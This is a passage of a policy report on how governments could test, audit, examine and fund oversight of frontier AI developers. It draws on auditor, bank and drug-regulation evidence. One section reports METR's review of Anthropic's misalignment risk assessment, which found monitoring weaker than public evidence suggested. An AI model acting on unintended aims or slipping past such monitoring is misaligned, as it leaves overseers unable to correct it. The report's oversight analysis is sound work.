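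The case for combining testing and regulation in one body is that companies can otherwise ignore findings without consequences. American car safety works partly because one agency crashes cars, publishes the data and sets the standards that manufacturers must meet. The European Commission can similarly both demand access to a general-purpose AI model and restrict it. A regulator with its own testers can also ask for the exact test it needs instead of waiting for another body to find the time.

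A testing body without legal powers can sometimes change what companies do by publishing its results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private body funded by American insurers, cannot order carmakers to do anything. In 2012 it introduced a crash test in which a front corner of the car hits a barrier, and only three of the first 11 luxury cars tested were rated good or acceptable. Manufacturers changed their designs because buyers cared about the ratings. But the insurers' institute can buy cars and publish the results without asking carmakers, whereas an AI institute needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model and may also need it to publish the results.

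In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made different proposals about whether the government could block a model's release. OpenAI would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a check is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If CAISI were understaffed, it would miss deadlines, and companies would only have to wait before releasing their models. Anthropic proposed a system closer to aircraft certification, in which the government could stop or reverse the release of a model that failed.

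The draft Great American AI Act would move towards combining testing with regulation by having CAISI license private auditors as well as test models. The same staff might then depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model while deciding whether that developer's auditor keeps its licence.

The current American arrangement has some of the disadvantages of both designs. CAISI's findings are not binding, but the centre is part of the Commerce Department, which controls exports, and a company that shows CAISI an alarming result knows that the Commerce Secretary could use it to stop the model. Companies therefore have less reason to be candid, and the testers still have no formal say in the decision.

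A better division of powers would give the institute a legal right to test the most capable models before release, and give a separate regulator the power to block them. Whenever the institute reported a serious danger, the regulator would have to respond in writing within a few days, so there would be a record of its reasons if it chose not to act. No company could avoid a test by refusing, but companies would probably be somewhat less open than under a voluntary system. The institute would therefore still need good relations with them to get more information than the law required.

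## Using private evaluators and resident examiners

A government that can't examine every frontier developer itself can require the companies to hire private auditors, or it can station its own officials inside them. Private auditors may know more about the technology, but their income usually depends on the companies they judge. Resident officials don't have that conflict of interest, but after years of working alongside a company's staff, they can become just as reluctant to criticise it.

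### How a licensed auditor would work

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, requires a firm that wants to become an IVO to apply to the new Under Secretary for AI Security with a plan. The plan describes the firm's tests and measures, how it would keep them current, how it would get companies to correct weaknesses, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary can grant a licence only after finding that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

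Each of the largest developers then hires a licensed IVO, which can ask for unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems, including models the company uses only internally. At least every six months, the IVO reports on whether the company's safety measures are good enough. The company and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time, so the company can't rewrite the final version before officials read it. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

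The bill's yearly audit, which also applies to somewhat smaller developers, is less demanding. The auditor needs no licence and mainly checks whether a company follows its own published safety framework, whereas an IVO has to judge the framework itself. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit easily.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the firm misled officials about its plan, lost its independence or fell behind the technology. The Under Secretary must also do so if a model that the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomes this design because the law would not prescribe a single testing method. Competing firms could improve their methods, and the government could remove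 firms whose work failed in practice.

The exception for reported weaknesses encourages an IVO to report real problems, but also to report every conceivable one, because a long list protects its licence. Officials might then have to work out which of fifty warnings mattered. The licensing rules could limit this by requiring IVOs to rank their findings and identify any that should delay a release.

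The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers then have a year to hire an IVO, starting when Commerce first licenses one that has room for a client. Even if Commerce did that on the day the rules came out, a developer could go about 18 months after the Act passed without an IVO. If Commerce licensed none, developers would never have to hire one.

### Current and proposed audit rules

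Illinois's SB 315 is already law. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes independent audits as the main difference between SB 315 and the California and New York laws. The July FRONTIER text would override SB 315's audit provisions, and Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the state laws that the bill's preemption clause targets. Illinois companies might therefore spend 2027 preparing for audits that Congress then replaces with a different kind.

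The White House has asked for audits sooner, under an accord that six companies signed in September 2026. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the administration announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On December 3, officials from the Super Intelligence Force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by January 31, 2027.

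Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. Even so, the hiring deadline has some value, because it will show which firms are willing to do this work and what access companies will give them.

| Scheme | Who audits | When | Results go to | Force |
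|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER yearly audit | A third party the company hires; no licence | Yearly, starting a year after enactment | Company first; then government and public, with redactions | Fines for breaking the audit rules |
| FRONTIER IVO | A licensed firm the company hires | At least every six months | Company and government at once | Fines for refusing an IVO or access; licence revocation for the IVO |
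| MONITOR Act | An IVO | Before release | — | Government approval needed for release |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party | Yearly from 2028 | — | State law |
| White House accord | An external auditor the company hires | Hired by December 31, 2026; no finishing date | — | Voluntary |

An auditor's mistakes matter most under the MONITOR Act, because the auditor's assessment would inform the government's decision whether to approve a model. If a lenient IVO misses a danger, the model reaches the public with the government's approval. A careless audit under the accord would do less damage, since nobody has promised that a model with a good report is safe.

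### Who chooses, who pays and who sees the result

Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for its yearly audits and also bars the company and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. Letting companies pay spares taxpayers the cost of checking some of the world's richest companies, and a fixed fee rules out the most direct way to buy a favorable report, which is to pay more for one.

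But a fixed fee doesn't remove the pressure on an auditor who wants the contract again next year, because the company can pay in full for a critical report and then hire a more lenient auditor. This pressure would be unusually strong in AI because so few companies would need an IVO, and an IVO with two clients would risk half its income by offending one. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, approved misleading accounts even though the roughly $52 million it earned from Enron in 2000 was well under 1% of its worldwide revenue.

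More than half of Andersen's fees from Enron were for consulting and other services, so a rule covering only audit fees would not have applied to most of the money. An AI evaluator could also sell a developer safety research or staff training alongside the audit. The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs report their sources of funding, which would help officials notice such arrangements, but a ban on selling other services to audit clients would be simpler to enforce.

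Another objection is that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". After criticism of the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs suggested that later proposals would address its language on state laws and some of its other problems.

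Licensing sets a minimum standard for IVOs, but the company still chooses among those that meet it. A developer could interview every licensed IVO and hire the least demanding one. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends the usual remedies of rotating auditors and having someone other than the company select them. It also warns that hardly any firms are qualified to audit frontier AI, which would make rotation difficult at first.

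Supporters of private auditing see competition as a strength. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that the bill uses the expertise and capacity of industry specialists, while Commerce sets the licensing criteria and steps in only for imminent dangers. A senior OpenAI executive also endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Competition would produce better audits if customers wanted thorough ones, but a company may instead want a clean report before a product launch, so the government would have to choose the auditor.

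A company that receives a report first can argue for softer wording before anyone else has seen the original. The rule that officials receive an IVO's report at the same time as the company is therefore valuable, but it would not stop the company from asking for changes during the assessment. Auditors could log these requests, and the government could inspect the log.

### The Gujarat experiment

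The best evidence on auditor selection and pay comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required its more polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions and report each year to the environmental regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

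The four economists randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system. In that group, auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid from a central fund at a fixed rate, high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

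Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the researchers' independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their errors under the old one were not simply due to poor equipment or lack of skill.

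Factories in the new system also cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories. These had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. In a related experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists found that sending government inspectors to Gujarat factories more often did not significantly reduce average pollution, so better information seems to have helped more than extra visits.

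The main weakness of the 2013 study is that it made all its changes at once, so it doesn't show whether random assignment alone would have worked, or whether the auditors became honest mainly because they expected somebody to recheck their readings. A legislature that copied only the cheapest part of the scheme might not get similar results.

Applying the findings to AI is harder still. An auditor can measure the concentration of particles in a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but an IVO must judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, and two honest experts could disagree. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories to divide among many auditors, whereas a frontier AI scheme might have six companies and three auditors, too few for the government to repeat the experiment and measure the effect with any confidence.

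The incentives are similar enough to make the Gujarat system a better starting point than letting companies choose their own evaluators. Commerce could assign IVOs to developers, pay them from a levy on those developers and have a second team recheck part of the work. The second team could rerun a sample of cyber tests almost as directly as an inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions. For matters of judgement, two teams could assess the same evidence separately and explain any disagreements. Assignment need not be completely random, because some of the few qualified firms won't have the right expertise, but the developer should not choose.

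Rechecking audits would require changes to the FRONTIER Act's security rules. A company may forbid its yearly auditor to take notes or copy documents, and may require all review to happen on its premises. These restrictions protect model weights and trade secrets from theft. But if the auditor leaves with no record of which tests failed, nobody can check the audit later. The company could keep the audit files in a secure room that government reviewers can enter, as long as the company can't alter the files.

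### Auditing the auditors

American accounting had a similar problem with company-paid auditors. Before Enron collapsed in late 2001, the profession mostly regulated itself, and the large accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Congress replaced much of this in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes misconduct. Every year, the board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years.

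Companies still pay their auditors, but Congress moved the choice of auditor from executives to a committee of independent directors. It also barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit and made lead partners rotate off an audit after five years. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a fee on listed companies, so its funding doesn't depend on any audit firm keeping its clients.

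Some evidence suggests that these inspections help. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them and others in countries that blocked it. Auditors that the board could inspect more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls and warned that a client might fail. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits what happened in Gujarat when auditors expected rechecks.

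Inspections have not made audits reliable, however. In 2023 the PCAOB found that in about 46% of the audits it inspected, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board often picks difficult audits, so the rate for all audits was probably lower. The result is still poor after two decades of inspections, and accounting standards are far more settled than AI safety standards.

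The PCAOB's history also shows that a recheck loses much of its value if the auditor knows in advance which audits will be rechecked. From 2015, former and current PCAOB employees helped the accounting firm KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed and improved some of the files before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator would have to keep what it plans to recheck secret from people who may hope to work for the auditor later.

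It is also hard to punish an auditor when the market has very few of them. Andersen's criminal conviction in 2002, which the Supreme Court later overturned, destroyed the firm and reduced the large accounting firms from five to four. When prosecutors pursued KPMG over tax shelters in 2005, they settled for $456 million and avoided a charge that might have ruined it too. Commerce would be in a similar position if it had to revoke the licence of one of three IVOs. The threat would be more believable if officials could first fine the IVO, replace its managers or send in government evaluators.

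### What an outside reviewer could establish

Even an honest auditor may be unable to say whether a model is safe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, or acting on aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but largely for a reason that is not very reassuring.

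METR thought the models were probably safe, mainly because their abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This matters to a regulator reading the review, because limited ability stops being reassuring when the company trains a stronger model, while an assurance based on good safeguards could last longer.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for giving IVOs unredacted access, as the FRONTIER Act does, and for sending their findings to officials in full.

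METR could not rule out misalignment, and called the report "far from adequate" for doing so with confidence. It was also not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. A researcher can reasonably conclude this, but it is awkward for an IVO, which has to decide whether a company's measures are acceptable. The licensing rules should let an IVO report that the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion, and should make the company responsible for producing better evidence. Otherwise, an auditor under pressure could pass a company just because it found no serious danger.

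### When staff talk to evaluators

Evaluators can rarely learn what was left out from documents alone, so they need to speak with the company's researchers. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

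Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company has good reason to control who shares details of its models, since a leak could help thieves or competitors. But employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after contact with an evaluator may become more cautious, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. The next evaluator would then get less information and might never realize it.

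The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a right to question personnel, which removes some of the uncertainty about whether employees may speak to them. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill dropped the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. Section 113 of that draft would have banned developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

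Congress could restore that section and state that an employee may use a secure channel to give the assigned evaluator any information relevant to the assessment. The company could still discipline someone who sent the same information to a journalist or a rival. A dispute like OpenAI's would then depend on whether the employee had used the channel, which is much easier to establish than whether the employee had communicated appropriately.

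### Officials inside the companies

The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether the government needs private auditors, since there are only about five frontier developers. The US government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud computing services because there are too many for it to examine itself. With so few AI developers, the institute argues, government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. It also considers a mix of government and private assessors reasonable, because the work could grow as companies release more models.

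The SAFE AI Act draft would use on-site government evaluators, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes resident examiners. California lawmakers have proposed stationing independent safety auditors in frontier companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

The main advantage of a resident examiner is timing. A developer might train, test and begin using a model internally between two six-monthly IVO reports. A resident could attend the meeting where managers decide whether to start using it, and read the incident log on the day something goes wrong. Residents also see how a company behaves when it isn't preparing for an audit, including which tests it drops when a release is late.

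American bank supervisors have kept permanent teams of examiners at the largest banks for decades. Research on banks suggests that closer supervision reduces risk. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied what happened in 1983 when the regulator of savings institutions moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Many of its examiners did not move, and examinations became less frequent. Savings institutions in the affected region then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and their failures were costly.

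*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) found a similar benefit among large bank holding companies. Federal Reserve supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each of their regional districts, so two banks of the same size can receive different amounts of attention. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans and did not grow more slowly. But both studies concern the amount of supervision, so they can't show whether examiners need to work on site.

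Some well-known failures happened while resident examiners were in place. About 65 examiners from one federal regulator worked at JPMorgan Chase when its traders lost more than $6 billion in 2012. A Senate investigation found that the bank had kept important information from the regulator, but also that the regulator had not followed up on reports that the traders were breaking internal risk limits. The examiners were on site and could have asked about these reports.

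In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks. He found that examiners were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed, later said that her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 and denied that the finding was the reason. Segarra lost her lawsuit, but recordings she had made showed colleagues worrying about how to raise problems without upsetting Goldman.

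The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s and normally limits them to seven years at one site. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Inspectors had known about some warning signs, such as filters clogging with rust, but nobody connected them. The resident inspectors may have grown too used to the plant's minor faults, which is a risk even for officials who feel no loyalty to the company.

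These cases justify limiting what residents decide, but not excluding them. Residents should collect and report evidence, while officials elsewhere decide how to respond. The Federal Reserve made a similar change when it gave a committee in Washington more authority over the supervision of the largest banks. Residents should also be able to send headquarters written disagreements that their immediate superiors cannot remove.

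Rotating examiners is harder in AI than in banking. There are only about six companies to cover, so an examiner who moves every three years will soon know the secrets of several direct competitors. Companies may respond by telling resident examiners as little as the law allows. The regulator could move examiners between company postings and its own laboratory, and temporarily bar them from working for any developer they had examined.

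Residents and IVOs could offset some of each other's weaknesses. A resident could tell an assigned IVO which systems deserve a closer look, and the IVO could bring specialists in biology or computer security whom the government can't employ permanently. A second IVO, with no ongoing relationship with the company, could then recheck a few conclusions. This would put more people near the model weights, so the regulator would have to vet all of them and examine the most sensitive material on the company's own secure computers.

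## Paying for and staffing the body

A government that wants its own testers and resident examiners must fund them every year and recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they would examine. In the United States, the large sums in AI bills can mislead, because Congress funds agencies in two steps. An authorisation permits spending up to a certain sum, but the agency gets no money until Congress passes a separate law, called an appropriation.

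### What existing bodies receive

The table separates money that governments have provided from sums that have only been authorised, requested or planned. The last three rows show what established American regulators, accident investigators and auditors cost.

| Body | Money provided | Authorised, requested or planned | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million (2026) | $28 million requested for 2027; bills would authorise $20 million or $100 million a year | Less than a third of UK AISI's (2026) |
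| UK AISI | £66 million (2025–26) | £60 million a year to 2029–30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About 250, of whom about 90 technical (2025); over 100 technical (2026) |
| EU AI Office, safety work | Part of the Commission's budget; about €9 million of outside technical help put to tender (2025) | About 40 more posts across two units in 2027 | Over 40 in the safety unit (2026) |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $944 million (2025) | — | About 2,800 (2025) |
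| National Transportation Safety Board | About $140 million (2025) | — | About 430 (2025) |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | About $812 million (2025) | — | About 3,500 (2025) |

The statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriation set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The Commerce Department could therefore spend less than $10 million on the centre without breaking the terms. CAISI received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

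Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year. He proposed an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. At a hearing in July 2026 he estimated that the true figure would be close to $100 million. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029, and Representative Trahan's office says CAISI could also charge fees to IVOs and large developers. The centre would receive none of this money without an appropriation. Congress can also fund a body it has never authorised, as it does with CAISI.

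The administration's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The $11 million figure is slightly above the $10 million that Congress earmarked. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million, and the House committee's version would cut them slightly further. A small centre depends on its parent for lawyers, buildings and administration, so some of that cut would affect CAISI. The fiscal year began on October 1, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft on November 12. When Congress is late, agencies usually run on temporary funding at the old level and cannot start new programmes.

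### Who can cut the money

Under annual appropriation, the White House budget office can cut an agency's budget request, and Congress can cut it again. This gives voters some control over the agency, but it also gives anyone the agency has annoyed a yearly chance to punish it. In 2025, while GAO was investigating whether the administration had unlawfully withheld funds, a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half, though the final law kept it level. An AI body in the same position might survive too, but its staff would spend months unsure whether to look for other jobs.

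Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), set aside £60 million a year for UK AISI from 2026–27 to 2029–30 to maintain the institute's current operations. This lets the institute sign longer contracts and plan research with more confidence than CAISI can. But the sum is flat, so with inflation at 2.5% a year it would buy about 7% less by 2029–30. DSIT also kept the right to move money away from programmes that were not delivering. Control of the budget may move too, since Computer Weekly reported that a minister told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

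Ministers can also increase a body's funding substantially. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. Spread over three years, that would raise its annual budget by two-thirds. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the Budget also gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The new unit's work could overlap with the institute's, so the two may compete for the same few specialists.

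The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. In 2025 it charged $318 an hour to review applications, plus an annual fee of more than $5 million for each operating reactor. Congress still decides how much the commission may spend, but it has one less reason to cut that amount, because fees cover most of it and a cut would save taxpayers very little. Companies can't withhold payment after an unwelcome decision, but they can lobby to change the fees. Congress has capped the annual reactor fee, and in 2024 it ordered a lower hourly rate for companies developing advanced reactors. The resulting rate was less than half the normal one.

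Hourly billing would work poorly for AI testing because developers would have a financial reason to dispute every additional test, and the regulator would have little income between releases. A fixed annual charge, set by a formula based on revenue, would avoid both problems.

New York's RAISE Act creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services and funds it with a levy that divides its costs among large frontier developers. The department already charges banks and insurers for supervision. The legislature and governor, not the developers, control how much the department can spend. If Congress overrode the state law, developers could escape most of the office's work, and perhaps the levy.

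A few regulators receive money outside the normal budget process. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit set by law. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but it did not fully protect the bureau's funding. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the limit almost in half. After *Slaughter*, a president who wanted an AI commission to run out of money could appoint someone willing to refuse its funding.

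Companies can also donate resources. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the British government to give a new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, and the government is putting in £100 million. The conflict of interest is modest, because the laboratory's job is to detect biological threats. An institute that relied on such credits to evaluate the donors' models would be in a much weaker position, since either donor could stop giving after a bad report.

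### What drug-review fees did

The closest evidence on whether industry funding leads to regulatory capture comes from the FDA. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency to review their applications, whether or not it approves the drugs. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and fees now fund roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs.

In return for industry fees, the FDA promises to decide most applications by a deadline. Congress renews the system every five years, after the agency negotiates its targets with the industry. The law also stops the FDA from collecting fees if Congress lets tax funding fall below a minimum, so that fees add to public money instead of replacing it. Because of this protection, the agency could not accept new applications that required a fee during the government shutdown in autumn 2025. The fees also did not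 prevent the health department from announcing about 3,500 job cuts at the FDA earlier that year.

The money made reviews much faster. GAO reported in 2002 that the typical approval time for a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.1% in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after. GAO cautioned that the size of the difference depended on the years compared, and withdrawals are so rare that a few drugs can change the result.

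Other studies reached different conclusions about safety. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt and colleagues, 2005) found no significant change in drug withdrawals. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs took away at most 56,000. But *The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) found that faster reviews were associated with more serious side effects.

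*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs in the two months before its review deadlines. Those drugs were more likely to be withdrawn later or to receive the most serious safety warning than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff replied that errors in the data explained the result. The researchers corrected the data and still found the pattern, and a larger study by Carpenter and colleagues in 2012 found it too.

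These studies give little reason to think that companies bought approvals. The fees probably helped patients overall, because the FDA could hire more reviewers, but the accompanying deadlines may have led officials to approve some drugs too soon. A legislature could charge AI developers without making the same bargain. It could set the fee by law, give developers no role in negotiating the regulator's targets, and extend the review if the regulator misses a deadline instead of allowing the model to be released.

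A regulator funded by only a few companies also risks depending too heavily on each of them. Washington Mutual, a savings bank that collapsed in 2008, had supplied about 12% to 15% of its regulator's income. A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified hundreds of serious problems at the bank over five years, but their superiors rarely forced it to fix them. Banks could also switch to another regulator and take their fees with them. If six AI developers shared a regulator's costs equally, each would pay about 17%. They could not choose another federal regulator, so the pressure to be lenient would be weaker, but the regulator would still lose a large part of its budget if one company collapsed or left. A reserve fund and a minimum contribution from taxes would help.

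### What a full body might cost

Suppose a body tests every major release from six developers and stations examiners inside each company. The figures below are based on an assumed cost of $400,000 a year for each evaluator or examiner, including salary, pension, recruitment and equipment.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing releases | 6 developers × 8 releases × 12 evaluators × 6 weeks = 3,456 person-weeks, or 75 staff working 46 weeks | $30 million |
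| Resident examiners | 15 at each developer, 90 in total | $36 million |
| Computing | $500,000 for each of 48 releases | $24 million |
| Rule-making, enforcement and management | 100 staff at $250,000 each | $25 million |
| Secure premises | $40,000 for each of 265 staff | $11 million |
| **Total** | | **$126 million** |

CAISI's current funding of $10 million would pay for 25 of these specialists and leave nothing for computing. The $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act would cover everything except the residents, with about $14 million left over. If the six developers paid for the whole body, each would owe $21 million, or 0.4% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

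Doubling the number of developers adds the most to the budget, about $97 million, because it doubles the testing, the residents and the computing. Doubling the cost of each evaluator and examiner adds $66 million, and doubling the number of releases adds $57 million. The budget therefore depends more on how the law defines a covered developer than on salaries.

Doubling the cost of computing would add only $24 million to the total, but this cost is the hardest to estimate. Long tests of agents could easily cost ten times as much per release, which would raise the total to about $342 million. Developers could provide the computing for free, but they could then see which tests the government ran.

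The estimate for evaluators is also too low in one respect. Allowing for holidays and training, 75 evaluators can test five or six releases at a time, which is the average number under test. Companies tend to release models in clusters, in response to competitors, so the team would often be overloaded. It would also have no time to design new tests. For evaluators to spend half their time on this, the body would need another 75 people, which would add $33 million.

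### Competing for staff

The costing assumes salaries that ordinary civil service rules do not allow. The standard American federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, while frontier developers commonly advertise research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily make more in the private sector. The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI pay critical technical experts above the normal scale. Congress has given the main bank regulators similar freedom since 1989.

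Higher pay is only one way to attract technical staff. UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, far less than its recruits could earn at an AI developer, and has still grown to more than 100 technical staff. Its scientists get early access to unreleased models, publish research and can use some of the government's largest computers. UK AISI says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, which it could not buy with its annual budget.

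The European AI Office has had more trouble hiring. It has the strongest legal powers of the three bodies, but Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes the difficulty of finding qualified European citizens willing to live in Brussels. The office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety and compliance units together had 71 staff by August 2026 and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027. Those posts would come after the enforcement powers took effect.

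Security checks slow recruitment further, and an AI specialist with another offer may not wait for clearance. In September 2026, about 250 prospective employees of the US federal cybersecurity agency were waiting for theirs (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A new body could start recruits on unclassified work while they wait, if it had enough to keep them busy.

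Kratsios wants experts to serve "tours of duty", short periods in government before they return to industry or research. They bring current knowledge, and many would accept lower pay for two years but not for twenty. But constant turnover leaves posts empty. If every evaluator stayed two years and each replacement took six months to arrive, a fifth of the posts would be empty on average.

Government bodies can fill some staffing gaps through secondments, in which another employer lends them staff. DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) credits an expert exchange programme and a new AI recruitment team with bringing outside specialists into the British government. American law lets universities and some nonprofits lend people to federal agencies for up to two years, with a possible extension, but ordinary companies cannot use this route. The draft Great American AI Act would require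 outside fellows doing AI work, and the heads of their agencies, to certify that the fellows will not perform functions reserved for government, so a borrowed researcher could help run a test but an official would have to decide how to respond to the result.

### Moving between regulator and company

Staff who come from industry or leave for it can have conflicts of interest. American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific case they worked on. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency. These rules still let most officials take a job at a company they regulated. A stricter rule bars bank examiners with senior responsibility for a particular bank from working for that bank for a year after they leave.

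Research on whether the prospect of future jobs influences officials is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more people moved between banks and regulators when enforcement was strict. That fits a different explanation, that banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of complicated rules. Like patent examiners, AI evaluators make many technical judgements that outsiders rarely check.

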